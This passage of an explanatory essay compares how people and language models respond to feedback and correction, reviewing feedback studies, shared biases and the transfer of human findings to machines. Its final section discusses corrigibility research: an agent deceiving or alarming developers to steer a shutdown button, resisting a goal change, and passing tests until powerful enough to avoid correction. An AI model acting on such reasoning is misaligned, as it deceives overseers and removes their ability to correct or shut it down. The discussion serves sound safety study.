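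Comparisons are fairer between models that perform similarly at first. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro initially did almost equally well on a set of hard mathematics problems, but that GPT-5 did better after several rounds of feedback. Larger Gemini models also tended to do better than smaller ones on the paper's four kinds of task, though every model had a lot of room to improve.

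The largest differences appeared in a planning task. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) asked four models to solve 50 sliding-tile puzzles by listing moves, without writing code. After a failure, a model could make up to three more attempts, continuing from its last valid position. The most detailed feedback identified what had gone wrong and gave the length of the shortest solution. With its best combination of instructions and feedback, GPT-5-Thinking went from solving 15 puzzles to solving 34. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini never solved more than nine, and Llama 3.1 8B solved none.

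Some of GPT-5-Thinking's improvement came from having extra attempts rather than from the feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini both reached nine solved puzzles when the researchers let them continue with no information about the mistake. With a different set of instructions, GPT-5-Thinking got worse as the feedback became more detailed.

Llama 3.1 8B can use feedback well on some tasks. In the text-revision experiment from *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, it met all the conditions 76% of the time, while Qwen3 32B, with four times as many parameters, did so 56% of the time. Llama also did better when the researchers gave it and three other small models the same drafts with word counts to meet. It succeeded 76% to 85% of the time and the others 8% to 34%, so better first drafts don't explain its success. Qwen3 32B often cut too much when a draft was too long and added too little when it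 was too short. How well a model uses feedback therefore depends on whether it can make the change required, and a model that can add 12 words to a paragraph may not be able to plan 20 moves ahead.

The strongest models in that experiment had little trouble with any of the conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 99.8% of the time and Claude Opus 5 99.0%, compared with 17.4% for the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B. These figures include texts that were right at the first attempt, so they overstate how much feedback helped.

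All of these comparisons between strong and weak models used feedback that was meant to be correct. They roughly measure the correction rate but not the cave rate, so they would not reveal a model that gave way too easily. Lee measured both, but only in small models, and found that the gap between the two rates was almost the same for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B when they could write long replies.

Solving a problem on the first try and learning from feedback also seem to be partly separate abilities. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) paired 13 open models as students and teachers on mathematics, programming, language puzzles and visual puzzles. Each student had up to ten attempts at a problem and received feedback from the teacher after each failure.

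The researchers also let students retry without feedback to measure how much the feedback contributed. On the mathematics problems, students gained 37 points when each had its best teacher and 21 points with no teacher. Retrying without feedback also produced about half of the gain in the other three subjects. In most cases, feedback that a model wrote for itself added little to the gain from retrying.

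Differences between students accounted for at least 77% of the variation in how much they improved, and differences between teachers for at most 12%. As a student, GPT-OSS-120B solved more problems than Gemma4-31B on the first attempt in three of the four subjects, but Gemma usually gained much more from feedback and was ahead after ten attempts.

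## Which human findings carry over to learning systems

Language models sometimes behave like the people in earlier experiments. Luchins's volunteers kept trying variations of a method that had stopped working, and small models often rewrite a command that has just failed. But similar behaviour can have different causes, so a remedy that works for people may do nothing for a model.

Biologists face this problem when they test chemicals on animals. Aflatoxins, which are poisons from mould, cause cancer in rats, but researchers found no such effect in mice. They could not ethically feed the poisons to people to learn which animal humans resemble. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* describes how they instead compared, stage by stage, how each species processes them. The first stage was similar in all three. In the next, mice were very effective at making the poisons harmless, while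 rats and humans were not, so rats were the better guide to the risk for people.

The philosopher Daniel Steel uses this case to illustrate a general method. *Comparative process tracing*, Russo's (2009) review of Steel's book, explains that the method compares mechanisms at the points where the two systems are most likely to differ.

### What an inference from people to machines needs

A long list of similarities between two cases is not enough to carry a finding from one to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an absurd example. "Has the same colour as" obeys the same logical rules for swans as "has the same length as" does for lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect lines of the same length to do so. The philosopher Paul Bartha therefore asks what connects the known similarities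 to the conclusion in the familiar case, and whether the same connection could hold in the new one.

A finding about correcting people carries over to an artificial system only if its mechanism can be described without mentioning human biology or social life, and there is evidence that the system has that mechanism. People and systems must also be measured in the same way, or researchers may mistake a difference between two tests for a difference between people and machines.

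Similar behaviour is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, criticise researchers who infer that a network does what people do because its output matches human behaviour. A network that worked like a brain might well produce such a match, but so could one that worked quite differently. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) compares this inference to concluding that one clock must be digital inside because another is.

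Language models can also resemble people because they have learned from text about people. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and a Qwen model about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. When told that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, the models favoured Tenits themselves, though less so when this meant giving up more money. They also favoured Tenits when told that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, even though that preference shows no bias towards Tenits, only a choice of the larger amount. In another experiment, the models were given scientific papers on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The stronger the loss aversion in the paper, the more of it the models showed, even though the papers described it as a bias. A model might therefore act like a stubborn expert because it has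 learned from text about such experts, rather than because of its own skill.

Researchers disagree about how much to infer from biases that people and models share. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) takes them as a sign that models use at least functionally similar shortcuts, while *CogBias* (2026) holds that the underlying mechanisms differ fundamentally. A shared bias is a good reason to look for a shared shortcut, but researchers have to rule out that the model is just imitating people before concluding that they share one.

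Scepticism can also go too far. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn against judging models by human standards without a good reason. In one study they discuss, people seemed better than models at handling sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received instructions and practice and the models had not. When another researcher gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better. It would be similarly unfair to compare chess players who had unlimited time with a model that must answer within 96 tokens.

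### Applying the test to each mechanism

| Mechanism | Describable without human biology or social life? | Present in artificial systems? | Comparable measurements? | Likely to carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent patterns come first | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Weak feedback leaves errors in place | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Well-grounded confidence lowers the optimal weight | Yes | Models follow it unreliably | Partly | Yes, as a standard |
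| Automaticity | Yes | In part | No | Doubtful |
| Entrenchment | Yes | Similar outcome only | No | Doubtful |
| Ageing | No | No | No | No |
| Reputation and control over careers | No | No | No | No |
| Felt entitlement | No | Possibly as imitation | No | No |
| Outdated schooling | Partly | Training data also go out of date | No | Mostly no |

**Frequent patterns.** Anderson's theory of strong rules and Logan's theory of stored memories both imply that the response that has fitted most often tends to come first. This doesn't require a brain, so it could also apply to a language model, which learns from the start to predict what usually comes next.

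*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested models on an altered version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant chooses one of three doors, the host opens another with no prize behind it, and the contestant should switch to the remaining door. In the altered version the contestant should stay, but several models still recommended switching. *BrainBench* (2026) found a similar weakness with questions about whether to walk or drive to places like a nearby car wash. Walking is usually sensible for a short trip, but these trips require bringing the car. Models got only 40% of such questions right on average.

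It is less clear whether the relationship with skill carries over. *MedEinst* (2026) tested models on medical cases with subtle evidence against the obvious diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than less capable models at ordinary diagnosis, but it chose the obvious diagnosis despite this evidence more often than they did, 60.9% of the time. The paper concludes that stronger models are more likely to overlook such evidence, although it also reports no meaningful correlation between size and robustness. A model that can't make the usual diagnosis can't get stuck on it, just as the familiar pattern couldn't keep the class C chess players from a shorter win they wouldn't have found anyway. In chess, interference from the familiar pattern rose with skill and then fell, and these results could come from the rising part of such a curve.

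Researchers have also seen this kind of interference inside networks. Millière and Rathkopf describe small networks that learned to add as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Even after a network had developed a general method, memorised answers interfered with it until further training removed them. This looks like Logan's race between memory and calculation. But *Reason to Rote* (2025) found that language models use their general computations when they memorise, so memory and calculation may not be separate, competing processes in these models. The post office clerk could forget an old price and still read the table, but removing a memorised error from a model might also damage some of its reasoning.

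**Weak feedback.** A learner has no reason to change a response if the feedback looks the same whether the response is right or wrong, as it did for the Japanese doctors who gave antibiotics for colds. This applies even more strictly to a network, because training adjusts its parameters only according to the measured error. If developers train a model to summarise contracts but score the summaries only for readability, a readable summary that leaves out a penalty clause gets full marks. More training of the same kind won't correct the omission and may reinforce it.

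**Well-grounded confidence.** The formula for the optimal weight uses the accuracy of two estimates, whether they come from people or machines. A similar calculation works for questions with a right answer. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, a user is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When exactly one of them is right, it is the model 86% of the time. If the model's accuracy improves to 99%, this rises to about 99%, so the better model should defer to the same user less often. If the 90% model is instead talking to a specialist who is right 95% of the time, the model is right in only 32% of such disagreements and should usually defer.

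Models don't reliably follow this rule, though. Kumaran and colleagues found that they gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them.

The closest parallel to human automaticity comes from *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025), which followed models as they trained on reasoning tasks. The models' written reasoning grew longer, peaked and then shrank. After training, they still performed well when the researchers removed the reasoning altogether. This resembles an experienced driver changing gear without thinking it through.

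But shorter reasoning doesn't show that a model's practised response is hard to interrupt, the way it is in people. To test that, researchers could save copies of a model before and after its reasoning gets shorter, tell each copy that a rule of the task has changed, and see which ones keep applying the old rule. If the later copies did worse even when allowed to reason at length, the parallel with people would be much stronger.

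**Entrenchment.** An entrenched expert and a network that has lost plasticity both become harder to change after long training, but that may be all they have in common. Dane's idea concerns new information that conflicts with organised knowledge of a domain. Networks that had lost plasticity also struggled with unrelated material, such as a new language, and some had never become expert at anything. Dane expected a changing environment to keep experts flexible, but Dohare and colleagues' networks lost plasticity while training on a constant stream of new tasks. Resetting idle units helped the networks, but nobody can do that to a human expert.

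**Ageing, status and schooling.** A stored model's parameters don't change with age, so if it does worse in ten years, the world has changed. A model also has no job to protect and no former students who review its rivals' papers. No social norm excuses its dogmatism, although it might imitate people who follow such a norm. A developer could test for this imitation by asking a model to play an eminent surgeon and then a trainee, and giving it the same sound and unsound corrections in each role.

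Outdated schooling has a parallel in AI systems, because a model has no information about events after its training data end unless someone supplies it, but developers can see this problem without studies of doctors. The findings about doctors also depend on when the doctors trained, how they kept up and which patients they saw, none of which applies to a model. A developer can give the model a new guideline or retrain it.

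### What machines make easier

Steel's method is for cases where nobody can test the target directly, but researchers usually can test an existing model. Knowing enough about a model to justify an inference from people may therefore make the inference unnecessary, a difficulty Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. Researchers can still take ideas for experiments from human studies. For example, Bilalić and colleagues moved one bishop to remove the familiar checkmate, and the same change would work just as well on a chess program.

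Researchers can also run far more tests on models than on people. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) examined eight biases in 45 models and collected more than 2.8 million responses. But asking one model 1,000 times is not like testing 1,000 people, because it gives a precise result for that model and little evidence about others. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that a mechanism found in one language model may be missing from another.

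Corrections are also easier to deliver to AI systems than to people. Feedback to doctors improved their adherence to recommended practice by only a few percentage points, and each doctor had to make the change separately. If a thousand hospitals use copies of one model, its developer can correct the model once and replace every copy. If the correction does damage, the developer can restore the previous version, while a surgeon can't go back to an earlier technique so easily. However, a bad correction also reaches every hospital at once.

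### Whether a system would allow correction

These advantages depend on the system not interfering. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Such a system would let its programmers change it or switch it off, and would not deceive or manipulate them. It would repair broken safety measures, or at least report the problem, and would make sure that any systems it built were corrigible too.

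A corrigible system would let its programmers switch it off even if it calculated that they were making a mistake. Responsiveness to correction is different, because it includes resisting unsound corrections. A model could have both properties, for example by refusing to say that 7 × 8 is 54 while doing nothing to prevent its developers from retraining it.

Soares and colleagues argue that most agents with goals would not be corrigible by default. Suppose a scheduling agent's only goal is to deliver as many parcels as possible on time, and its developers decide to change that goal because they forgot about drivers' rest. Fewer parcels would arrive on time under the new goal, so the agent's current goal gives it a reason to prevent the change. This is true even if the agent understands that the developers made a mistake, because its goal is to deliver parcels, not to do what they meant.

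Soares and colleagues proved that the obvious remedy, giving the agent points for shutting down when someone presses a button, can give it a reason to prevent the press or to cause it. Suppose the agent expects 100 points if it keeps running, and there is a 50% chance that the developers will press the button. It could deceive them to cut that chance to 10%, or alarm them to raise it to 90%, but either would reduce its points for running to 95. The table shows its expected score.

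| Points for shutting down | Do nothing | Deceive the developers | Alarm the developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 87.5 | 27.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 200 | 150 | 105.5 | 189.5 |

If the agent gets too few points for shutting down, it does best by avoiding the button, and if it gets too many, it does best by frightening the developers into pressing it. Making shutdown worth as much as continuing removes both incentives, but then the agent has no reason to give up even one point to repair a broken button. None of the solutions that Soares and colleagues examined met all their requirements.

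This argument rests on what an agent is trying to achieve, not on how skilled it is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Skill still matters, because an agent whose goal gives it a reason to resist can't disable a button unless it can work out how.

Studies of experts therefore neither support nor refute the argument. The Lebanese chess players wanted to win, and the master's advice showed them a better way to do it. Nobody tried to change their goal. Even if every expert welcomed every sound correction of that kind, the scheduling agent would have the same reason to protect its goal.

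Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) raise another objection in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. If someone saving for a boat loses interest and stops saving, they have not failed to pursue a goal, because they no longer have it. This seems right about people who have already changed their minds, but it is less convincing when the change is still to come. Someone who wants a boat next year has a reason to refuse a pill today that would remove the desire. An agent that plans ahead for its present goal has the same reason to resist a change to that goal, but an agent that cares only about the next moment does not.

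The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what agents with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. Gallow found some bias towards preserving those desires, but concluded that such biases give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

Another objection is that the argument assumes an agent that consistently maximises one fixed goal, which today's language models may not do. They don't even revise their beliefs consistently. Further training caused Ji and colleagues' models to drift back towards their earlier behaviour after alignment training, so the drift isn't evidence that the models were protecting a goal.

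Developers can also try to shape a model's attitude to correction. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its Claude models, says that most foreseeable cases of unsafe AI could come from harmful values, limited knowledge or a lack of wisdom. It asks Claude to give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development, generally even above its other ethical aims, because training may have left a model with mistaken beliefs or flawed values. A surgeon might similarly agree in advance to stop operating whenever a review board says so, even if they are sure at the time that the board is wrong.

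Training a model on such a document doesn't guarantee the intended result, and later training can weaken earlier safety training. Tests can catch many failures, but Soares and colleagues point out that an agent with the wrong goal might cooperate only until it was powerful enough to avoid correction. Until then, it would pass the same tests as a corrigible agent.
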